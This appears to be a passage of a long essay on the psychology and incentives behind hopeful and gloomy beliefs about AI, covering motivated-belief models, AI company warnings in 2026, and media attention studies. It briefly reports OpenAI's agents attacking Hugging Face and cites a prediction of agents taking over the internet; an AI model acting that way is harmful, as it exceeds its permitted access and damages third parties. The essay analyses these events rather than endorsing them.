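*K* is a person's stake in being right. An official who decides which AI systems a hospital may use has a large stake, because her mistakes can hurt patients and end her career. A voter who wonders whether AI will wipe out humanity has a very small one. If she is wrong, she might cast one vote differently, and the outcome will almost certainly be the same. Denying the danger therefore makes almost no difference to what happens to her, even if a million people like her could together have changed the outcome.

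The formula favours hope only if thinking about the disaster is unpleasant. Some people may enjoy feeling that they see what others miss, or may have friends who admire them for it. For them *D* is negative, and the belief that suits them overstates the true risk. With *D* = −1 and *K* = 10, the same person would believe in a risk of 25%. When being wrong has little effect on them, people can exaggerate the risk as easily as deny it.

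Some evidence suggests that people are less optimistic when more depends on being right. Brunnermeier and Parker cite experiments in which people gave optimistic probabilities mainly when nothing depended on the answer, and they note that weather forecasters and professional odds-makers predict very accurately. But people can stay optimistic even when they have a lot to lose. Bénabou describes a study of managers who packaged mortgages for sale before the 2008 financial crisis. They were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than lawyers who worked in property or financial analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. This is consistent with the formula, in which the size of the bias depends on *D* divided by *K*. The managers had a lot to lose by being wrong, but their jobs depended on the same housing market, so the truth would also have been dreadful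 to think about.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, people are also optimistic about whatever position they hold. An investor overestimates the return on what she has bought. She may even buy something that loses money on average if it offers a small chance of an enormous gain, because owning it lets her dream about winning. A share in a company that might build AGI has some of this appeal. But someone who bets against the share takes comfort in expecting it to fall. In one of their examples, an asset has a 75% chance of a small gain and a 25% chance of a larger loss. The market settles with 78% of people too hopeful about the asset and the other 22% too gloomy. A general preference for pleasant beliefs can therefore leave investors disagreeing about AI.

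### When denial spreads

Bénabou models how a person's comfort also depends on what other people do with bad news. If a company's staff all share in the results of a project and see the same warning that it is in trouble, each employee can accept the warning and stop, or put it out of her mind and carry on. Accepting it means she has to live with expecting a bad result until the outcome is known, while ignoring it keeps her cheerful but wastes her effort.

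An employee's colleagues affect how painful it is for her to face bad news. In some projects, carrying on still does a bit of good even when things go badly. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff keep issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. Her colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm then improves her prospects, so she has less reason to deny the bad news. Other projects do more damage the longer people continue, as when a bank keeps accumulating risky mortgage securities that may turn out to be worthless. Her colleagues' denial then worsens her prospects, which makes the truth more painful and tempts her to deny it too. Her denial in turn makes things worse for them. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

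The employees in the model deny the warning because each of them would feel worse facing it. Everyone has the same information, so they can't be copying colleagues who seem to know more.

Bénabou works out when a group can get stuck like this. Let *g* be the chance, before any news arrives, that the project is a good one. Let *H* be its value if it is good, *L* its value if it is bad, and *w* the share of each person's result that depends on everyone else. A realistic group can stay realistic, and an otherwise identical group can stay in denial, when

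(1 − *g*)(*H* − *L*) < *w*(−*L*)

Take a project that is worth 10 if it goes well and −10 if it goes badly, with a 90% chance of going well. The left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 10*w*, so the condition holds if more than a fifth of each person's result depends on the others. If the chance of success is only 50%, the left side is 10 and the condition can never hold. Groups are therefore most at risk when the venture usually pays off but occasionally ends in disaster. (People's feelings about the future also have to be moderately strong. If they hardly care, everyone faces the facts, and if they care enormously, everyone denies them.)

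In the model, denial doesn't spread if other people's optimism does some good, if members can easily leave, or if they expected trouble from the start. Very bad news can also end denial, because acting on a false belief becomes too harmful. But when members' outcomes depend heavily on one another, or when they had been nearly certain of success, worse news can instead push a realistic group into denial.

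Prices usually work against shared delusions because an investor can profit from other people's mistakes. Bénabou finds an exception for assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as houses and stakes in start-ups. An investor who keeps buying these after warning signs appear makes the eventual crash worse. The truth is then worse for everyone who already owns the asset, which gives them more reason not to admit it.

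Bénabou supports the model mainly with case studies. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never moved the money, although they could have at nearly any point. Employees of the bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. These cases fit the model, but laziness or loyalty would produce the same figures. Bénabou wrote that there was not yet a formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

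The danger that AI optimists might be denying looks like the kind that spreads denial. If advanced AI is dangerous and most people ignore this, everyone's prospects get worse, and no individual can do much about it or leave. Bénabou mentions global warming as a similar problem. But the polls show that a great many Americans say they are worried, so the public as a whole doesn't seem to be in denial. Bénabou's model may fit an AI company better, since its employees often have their savings and careers tied to one uncertain project. He finds that staff in a hierarchy tend to follow their leaders into realism or denial.

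### Not looking

Avoiding bad news takes less effort than denying it after you've heard it. According to Bénabou, Karlsson and colleagues found in 2009 that far more investors check their portfolios online when the market has risen than when it has fallen. Economists call this the ostrich effect.

That finding also has explanations that don't involve fear. An investor might log in on a good day because she is thinking of selling, or because she enjoys seeing her balance go up. And if she has no plans to trade, she loses almost nothing by not looking.

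However, people avoid information even when they lose money or risk their health by doing so. In both of the intelligence-test experiments, a significant fraction of participants gave up money to avoid learning their exact score. Many people refuse tests for HIV or for genes that raise the risk of certain cancers, although the result could help them get treatment. They refuse even when the test is anonymous and the country has universal health insurance and strict laws against discrimination.

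Some people who skip articles about AI catastrophe are probably doing the same thing, but others find the subject boring or don't believe the claims. Researchers can't distinguish these readers by counting clicks.

### Death, doubling and distance

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction haven't produced a mass movement. Their paper is partly a guide for campaigners, and several of them work for organisations that want the public to demand stricter rules on AI, so they have no obvious motive to downplay the danger.

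The first reason Trippenbach and colleagues give comes from terror management theory, which holds that thoughts of death cause deep anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. On this account, a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" briefly gets attention, but then most people become defensive and dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite older research on death in other settings, including conversations about cancer care.

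That research is less reliable than they suggest. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had just written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Laboratories in a project called Many Labs 4 repeated the experiment and found no such effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Supporters of the theory replied that the project had broken its own published plan by including laboratories with too few participants. When they excluded those laboratories, they found the effect in the ones that had taken expert advice. Other researchers then reanalysed the data under many different rules for whom to include and still found little support for the effect. The project tested only one of the theory's results, but it was among the best known.

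The theory predicts that frightened people will hold more firmly to whatever they already believe, so even if it is right, it doesn't clearly predict hope about AI. Reading about extinction might make someone who trusts technology companies trust them more, and make someone who has always thought them reckless surer of that.

The second reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every six months. After three years it can do tasks that take 64 hours. Someone who sees the length grow from one hour to two, and expects it to grow by another hour every six months, will predict seven. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments in which even highly educated people made this kind of mistake, including people who knew about the bias. They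 argue that the bias makes scenarios of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic.

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth would make hopeful scenarios feel unrealistic as well. A person who can't imagine machines improving fast enough to threaten humanity will have just as much trouble imagining them curing every disease within ten years. This bias may help explain why the public expects slower progress than experts do, but it gives people no reason to prefer the hopeful scenarios. Doubting a forecast of exponential growth isn't always a mistake, either, since the doubling may stop.

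The third reason is that people remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives. This seems to favour hopeful stories a little. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the closest thing most people know is a film about killer robots. A cure for cancer is also in the future, but almost everyone has known somebody with cancer, and anyone can picture having more free time.

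Still, a distant catastrophe can move people. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though no full nuclear war had ever happened. They attribute its effect to the fact that people knew about Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This explanation is plausible, but it is their own untested idea. It also suggests that the problem is unfamiliarity more than fear of death, because few subjects bring death to mind as strongly as nuclear war.

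### Tests closer to AI

In their one test on AI itself, in October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about the risks of AI, four at a time, and asked which were the most and least compelling. The 18 messages covered six themes, and each person answered 15 of these questions. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive, ranking existential risk fourth out of six.

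The test shows which messages people prefer as a call to action, but not why. The researchers didn't measure anxiety about death or ask whether respondents thought extinction was likely. A person might rank the extinction message last because it frightens her, because she finds it far-fetched, or because signing a petition seems too weak a response to extinction. Some other results count against the fear-of-death explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also grim, but they did better than those about existential risk. The children's theme was among the strongest, although people who talked about children in focus groups kept returning to the cases of real teenagers, including one who had killed himself.

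Every respondent also had to rank something as the least compelling, so extinction could come last even among people who take it seriously. Quinnipiac's September poll found widespread concern about human survival, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people refuse to consider extinction.

The nearest evidence on whether people weigh good and bad news about a shared danger differently comes from climate change. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* reports an experiment with about 600 people. It found that 47% gave more weight to good news about the climate, 33% gave more weight to bad news, and the rest treated both equally. The average difference was small. People who favoured good news did slightly less for the environment four weeks later, but taking a person's bias into account improved predictions of their behaviour by only about one percentage point.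 If beliefs about AI work in a similar way, the appeal of comforting news would make public opinion slightly more hopeful, though a third of people would give more weight to bad news.

Repeating the experiment with AI catastrophe would be difficult, because the method needs a true figure to show people. Researchers can look up how many people get cancer, but they have no comparable data on how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe. They could use the average estimate from a survey of experts instead, but a participant who ignored a frightening number might be protecting her peace of mind or might have noticed that the experts were guessing.

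## What people gain and lose by telling each story

People may prefer one story about AGI to another for money as well as comfort. An engineer may keep her worries to herself because her job and shares depend on other people's optimism, and a campaigner may exaggerate his worries because donors respond to fear. In 2026, people inside the AI companies gave a series of public warnings, which made it possible to compare these incentives with what people did.

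### Promises that turn into duties

Sociologists who study how promises shape new technologies call their field the sociology of expectations. Brown and Michael argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that promises give many ventures their momentum, especially while the technology still needs funding but nobody has shown that it is useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues add in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006) that a promise attracts money and allies, and gives those allies roles and duties.

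A laboratory might promise a machine that can do most office work within five years. Investors give it money, graduates turn down other jobs to join it, and a power company builds a plant to supply it. If the director starts to have doubts in the third year, admitting them would lose the investors money and make the graduates leave, so it's easier to say that the machine will take seven years. She may have been honest at the start. The promise also makes the machine more likely to be built, because it brings in the money and the graduates the laboratory needs.

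*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies these ideas to essays by the heads of AGI companies. The essays describe a future for all of civilisation and add technical claims that make it credible. Readers trust these executives because they work so close to the technology, but that work also gives them a stake in the future they promise.

Dario Amodei, for example, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where he is chief executive, on the promise that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The promise attracted staff. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. The promise also attracted investors, and by September 2026 Anthropic was seeking a stock market valuation of $2 trillion, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió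 lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* says that, as a result, Anthropic might have to amend the documents it had filed with the American securities regulator, and its bankers might lower the price or postpone the sale. Amodei had only softened the promise, and in November he still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. The theory would predict this of someone with so many people depending on him. But he also gave reasons, such as the danger of authoritarian states developing advanced AI first, and he may simply believe them.

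The penalty is hard to find. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company listed its shares in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That is well below $2 trillion, but AI shares generally fell sharply that month.

### Worries that people keep to themselves

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. If many people do this at once, it can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others don't. In a 1993 study, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students felt less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student did.

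Kuran's theory explains how such a silence can end suddenly. Suppose all ten members of a team fear that their product is dangerous, but each will say so only after enough colleagues have. The first will speak without waiting for anyone, the second waits for one person, the third for two, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first speaks, then the second, and soon all ten have spoken. If the second person were slightly more timid and also waited for two, only the first would speak. The team would then look almost unanimously confident, although its members would be just as worried as before.

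The main evidence that people in AI companies sound less worried in public than in private comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI. In NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*, he says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He also said that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time" for humanity, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

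That is one man's account, and parts of it don't fit the theory very well. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. If so, they were not hiding a worry. People at Anthropic voiced the worry openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that works on keeping AI under human control, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei had been warning about AI for years. If people at Anthropic hid anything, it was how strongly they felt.

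A better test would ask employees anonymously how likely they think a catastrophe is, and then how they think their colleagues would answer. If most people gave a higher number for themselves than for their colleagues, that would be pluralistic ignorance.

### What speaking out costs

People who warn about extinction often complain that others dismiss them as "doomers". In a January 2026 essay, Amodei himself advised readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears extinction, objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei used the word as a slur to lower the status of anyone much more worried than he was. By September, Amodei (2026) was complaining in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accused Anthropic of "doomerism" too.

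The label carries some stigma, since people on both sides of it try to distance themselves from it. It is much less clear whether the label damages careers. To find out, someone would have to compare the pay and promotion of researchers who warn with those of similar researchers who don't, and so far the evidence is mostly anecdotes.

The best-documented personal loss is Coxon's. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. But he kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still had money in the industry he was criticising.

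Employees who receive shares only after a period of service lose more by leaving than by speaking out. Suppose an employee is due $1 million in shares in two months. She loses all of it if she resigns today, but only $20,000 if she stays and says something that lowers the share price by 2%. Her company could still fire her, but the shares mainly give her a reason to stay. Going by Bénabou's model of denial, staying may make it harder for her to admit to herself that the work is dangerous.

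Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after receiving their shares. They may have waited for the money, but they had also had more time to become worried.

### When warnings pay

Fear can be profitable as well. The computer scientist Andrew Ng lists the rewards in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Companies can use the supposed danger to push governments into adopting rules that burden their competitors. They can also impress investors, who may reason that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening predictions bring cheap publicity and let a company or politician pose as a savior. Some people may hope to sell services that help AI developers comply with the new rules.

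None of this has to be dishonest. Ng describes people who start with a mild warning, receive some praise for it and make the next one stronger. After a while they feel they have to stay consistent with what they've said.

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's most extravagant claims but presents them as dangers instead of benefits. Someone who warns that a chatbot's successor will take over the world, for example, accepts the company's claim that it will be extremely powerful. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom both believe AI is enormously powerful, and that both groups distract from the harm that ordinary automation already does. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that the promised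 date of AGI can keep moving into the future, which makes the hype unusually hard to disprove.

People can get funding to work on concerns about AI. Freethink reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on AI, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. Wilcox complains that a billionaire who backed Anthropic early on also helps fund a centre that supports journalism about AI, with grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more to institutions. These sums are tiny next to the value of the leading AI companies but large enough to support careers.

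Regulation could be worth far more. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies his theory to Amodei. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on audits, a company with $50 billion in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank would have to close. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this case against Anthropic and also doubts that its inspectors are independent. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, says it takes no money from AI companies. But part of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister.

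Perhaps the best argument that fear helps companies comes from Coxon himself, who said people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. If he is right, a frightening story can attract idealistic staff and give them a reason to build faster, even though everyone who tells it is sincere.

### The replies

Coxon says executives play down the risk of doom in public, and he insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". If doom were good advertising, one would expect them to exaggerate it. Hubinger's support makes Coxon's account more credible, though Hubinger was vouching for his colleagues' fear and not for how each of them talks to reporters.

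On the first trading day after Amodei's warnings in his September essay, shares slipped at the prospect of slower data centre construction, according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*. But Anthropic had no listed shares at that point, and a slowdown could hurt the firms that sell chips and building materials while protecting the lead of the firms that buy them.

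Messages about extinction came last in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Ng, who wants less talk of extinction, accepts in his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that they have largely failed, and concludes that campaigners are looking for whatever will turn the public against AI. That may be true of those who switched to other subjects. But the failure he describes is also some evidence that those who still talk about extinction are sincere, because people are more likely to keep using an unpopular message if they believe it.

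Amodei points out that he was working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. He also says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Outsiders can't easily check how much the company lost by these choices. Hot Air, a conservative site, argues that everyone involved was making billions.

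Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also claimed to be making a sacrifice. He said OpenAI would no longer sell shares to the public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety". Hindustan Times calls this a cheeky dig at Anthropic, since OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027. OpenAI was therefore giving up little by waiting.

### The warnings of 2026

If speaking out is risky for employees, we would expect them to keep quiet until it feels safe and then speak together, in careful words. If warnings benefit companies, we would expect companies to issue them willingly and ask for rules that suit themselves. People may also have been responding to evidence, in which case we would expect the warnings to follow frightening events.

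The first warning was an open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The letter began by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" and didn't mention extinction.

People seem to have waited to sign until it was safe. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz admires the letter's wording because it let people sign without wanting a slowdown now or agreeing about how bad things could get. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. The number of signatures therefore shows how many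 people wanted the option of slowing down, but it is much weaker evidence of how many were afraid.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another laboratory, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public list of names can create common knowledge where private conversations can't, so it is a good way to correct pluralistic ignorance.

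Signing the letter didn't take much courage, because employees were agreeing with senior people at their own companies. Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the letter in statements reported by Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply, but senior people from both had also signed.

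The week before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That could have made people more worried, or made it easier to admit a worry they already had. It would help to know how many people had agreed to sign before they heard about the attack.

Coxon's resignation in September is harder to explain as company marketing, because he gave up shares and said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. His post did get more than 115 million views within days, and Wilcox cites reports that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him as a sign that the warning wasn't spontaneous. But a sincere person who thinks everyone may die would also want publicity. A better reason for caution is that Coxon was predicting what the pressure to compete would do rather than revealing hidden wrongdoing. He told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic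 compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly helping to build the next AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readers called it everything from a marketing ploy to far too weak.

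Infobae points out that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let itself be inspected, and that slowing down depended on others. A company that slows down while its rivals don't loses customers and hardly reduces the danger, but if they all slow down, the danger falls and nobody loses ground. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could therefore have made this conditional promise whether he was sincere or calculating.

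The details of the rules might help distinguish sincerity from self-interest. Expensive audits hurt small companies most, which would benefit Anthropic. In November Amodei also proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. This would mainly restrain the leading companies and give the others time to catch up. If he kept supporting it after rivals had nearly caught up, that would be good evidence that he was sincere.

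President Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler would have replied that they ask for regulation because they don't expect it to bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance suspected the same thing and compared the companies' request to a Trojan horse, according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

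Trump's reaction fits the sociology of expectations well. The New Republic notes that his administration had bet heavily on data centres to drive the "Golden Age" he had promised, so accepting the warnings would have weakened that promise. Business Today reports that he wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Simple vote-seeking explains his reaction less well, because AP describes AI as a political liability before the November elections.

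Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has called the risks overblown, supported him. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that the two men agreed during a phone call on a podcast that there was too much alarmism. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should also discount Huang's reassurance, because Huang sells the chips.

The warnings didn't immediately bring the companies any favourable law. But later that month, a White House agreement with leading AI firms recommended steps similar to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators, as he notes in his second essay.

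### What a motive can tell you

Ng lists these motives but writes that any particular person's are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance matter most. A tobacco company that warned about the dangers of a rival's cigarettes would have been right, even though its motive was selfish.

A motive does affect how much you can learn from the bare fact that somebody gave a warning. Bayes' rule puts it in terms of odds:

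new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of a warning if there is danger ÷ chance of a warning if there isn't)

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. A chief executive who profits from alarm might warn you 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 80% of the time if it weren't. Her warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%. A researcher who would lose a lot by speaking might warn you 50% of the time if it were dangerous and 5% of the time if it weren't. Her warning should raise your estimate from 10% to about 53%.

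But that 5% has to include honest mistakes. If all of the researcher's friends believe in doom, she might resign and warn you 30% of the time even when the system is safe. Your estimate should then rise only to about 16%, although she has given up just as much. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, because people can make real sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

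Some claims can be judged with less reliance on the speaker's sincerity. OpenAI admitted that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, though it had strong reason to play the attack down, and METR investigated it. Amodei's prediction that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months goes well beyond that attack. People can judge the prediction by how quickly the agents' abilities are growing and whether the companies have fixed what went wrong, neither of which depends on what Amodei stands to gain.

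## Which AI stories get attention, and what they change

People can pay more attention to bad news and still find good news easier to believe. Clicking on a headline about killer robots takes little effort, and the warning would be useful if the danger were real. Believing the article is harder, because the reader then has to live with the dread. So she might click on an alarming story, read half of it and decide that the writer is exaggerating. Her click would make her look fascinated by doom, even though she might tell a pollster that she is optimistic about AI.

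### Negative words in headlines

Some of the best evidence that bad news attracts readers comes from Upworthy, a website that grew quickly in the early 2010s and presented itself as a source of positive news. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed each one to a random group of visitors and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, with about 105,000 headlines. It kept only the 12,448 experiments in which the headline varied. Visitors had seen those headlines more than 205 million times.

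The Upworthy experiments are much better evidence than the Guardian's comparison of its best-case and worst-case AI articles, because each experiment kept the story the same and changed only how the editors presented it. Robertson and colleagues used a standard dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive ones, such as "love" and "beautiful". In an average headline of about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

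Those percentages are relative. On average, 1.39% of people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or 32 extra readers for every 100,000 people. You would never notice this in your own behaviour, but an editor who tests headlines every day and keeps the winners would gradually choose more negative ones without meaning to. The effect of negative words was strongest for stories about government and the economy.

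Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, as did joyful words. Robertson and colleagues had predicted, before they saw the main data, that fearful words would attract readers. Sad words increased clicks, and the result for angry words was inconclusive. These findings give some reason to doubt that extinction stories attract readers, since such stories are more frightening than sad. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may matter more when people share articles, which others can see, than when they read them in private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* finds that people share negative articles more, but it covers all kinds of negativity, not only fear.

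Upworthy randomised which visitors saw which headline, but its editors chose the words. A headline containing "awful" may also have been more vivid or more specific, so the word itself may not explain the whole effect. The stories covered subjects like parenting and women's rights, so the effect could be larger or smaller for stories about AI.

Robertson and colleagues explain the bias by saying that bad news is useful because it lets people plan for a danger or avoid it. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, people in many countries also have stronger physical reactions to negative news. This seems to contradict the ostrich effect, in which investors avoid looking at their portfolios after a fall. Both could be true if people like to read about trouble in general but dislike checking whether it affects them personally. An extinction story is about trouble in general and also about the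 reader, which might be why fear puts some readers off, but nobody has tested this on AI.

### The issue-attention cycle

Even a story that attracts readers eventually loses them. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that attention to most American domestic crises follows a cycle of "heightening public interest and then increasing boredom", and that this reflects the workings of the media and the nature of the problems more than any change in real conditions. As Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) note, he published the article soon after the first Earth Day, when Americans were becoming much more worried about the environment. His cycle has five stages:

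1. **Pre-problem.** Experts and campaigners recognise a problem, but most of the public doesn't.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A crisis brings the problem to everyone's attention, and people are eager to solve it.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn how much a solution would cost, and their support weakens.
4. **Gradual decline.** Intense interest fades.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest", in a phrase quoted by the political scientist Matthew Cahn.

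AI extinction warnings fit the early stages of the issue-attention cycle well. Researchers had discussed the danger for years before May 2023, when leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement comparing it to pandemics and nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked at the end of that month. The subject soon reached the White House and Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*, and in November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. This order of events is typical, since *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) finds that organisations are busiest during the peak of public concern or just after it.

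Searches then fell, and the Bletchley summit hardly affected them. A smaller peak in August 2025 may not mark a revival, because Trippenbach and colleagues found that it accompanied a much larger jump in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of a California teenager's death. Searches for "AI regulation" had also stayed near zero until then.

These data are crude, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit, and a frightened person might type "will AI kill us" instead of "AI extinction". They also stop in September 2025. Other kinds of evidence point to a strong revival in 2026. More than a thousand AI company employees signed the July letter about pacing research, and Jacob Coxon's resignation post got over 115 million views within days. This could be one of Downs's "spasmodic recurrences" or a second alarmed discovery. His cycle allows for both, so it is hard to imagine what pattern of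 attention would prove it wrong.

Downs's stages fit AI better than his explanation for them does. He thought attention rose and fell largely regardless of real conditions, but the warnings of July 2026 came just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company. There is also little sign that the public lost interest because it discovered the sacrifices a solution would require. Most Americans still welcomed the idea of slowing AI down in the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, whereas President Trump objected to the sacrifices.

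Public concern about AI also persisted as searches for "AI extinction" fell. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited stayed at about half, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls around 60% remained concerned about losing control of AI. People who stop looking up a danger may simply have read enough about it and still be worried.

### Whether doom crowds out other worries

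In 2023, the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They feared that extinction stories would distract from problems such as biased software and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

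Participants outside the control group each read five headlines with short introductions, all about catastrophe, all about present harms or all about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

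The extinction headlines made people more concerned about extinction. On a five-point scale of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, they raised the average rating by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. In all groups, people still considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

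One result in the second experiment went the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so a few odd results were likely.

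The experiments therefore count against the idea that one worry pushes out another, at least in the minutes after reading. But people answering a survey can say they worry about everything, while newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. A government that devotes a summit to extinction might neglect biased hiring software even if voters worry about both. Critics who complain of distraction often mean this kind of neglect, and an experiment on readers can't show whether it happens.

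### Which messages people say would move them

Concern doesn't always lead to action. In their message test, Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages were likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. People most often picked messages about jobs and children, and extinction came last. The test didn't track whether people later took any of these actions.

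A message about jobs may win a comparison with other messages and still prompt few calls to Congress. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Wording also affected the scores. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so better-worded messages about extinction might have raised that theme's score, though probably not enough to rival jobs.

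The researchers are also campaigners. They want the public to demand protection from harms it already recognises, and they hope the resulting rules, such as compulsory safety tests and outside audits, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A poor score for messages about extinction supports that strategy. But the respondents did the ranking, so the researchers' preferences probably don't explain the whole result.

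### A lecture and a reading packet

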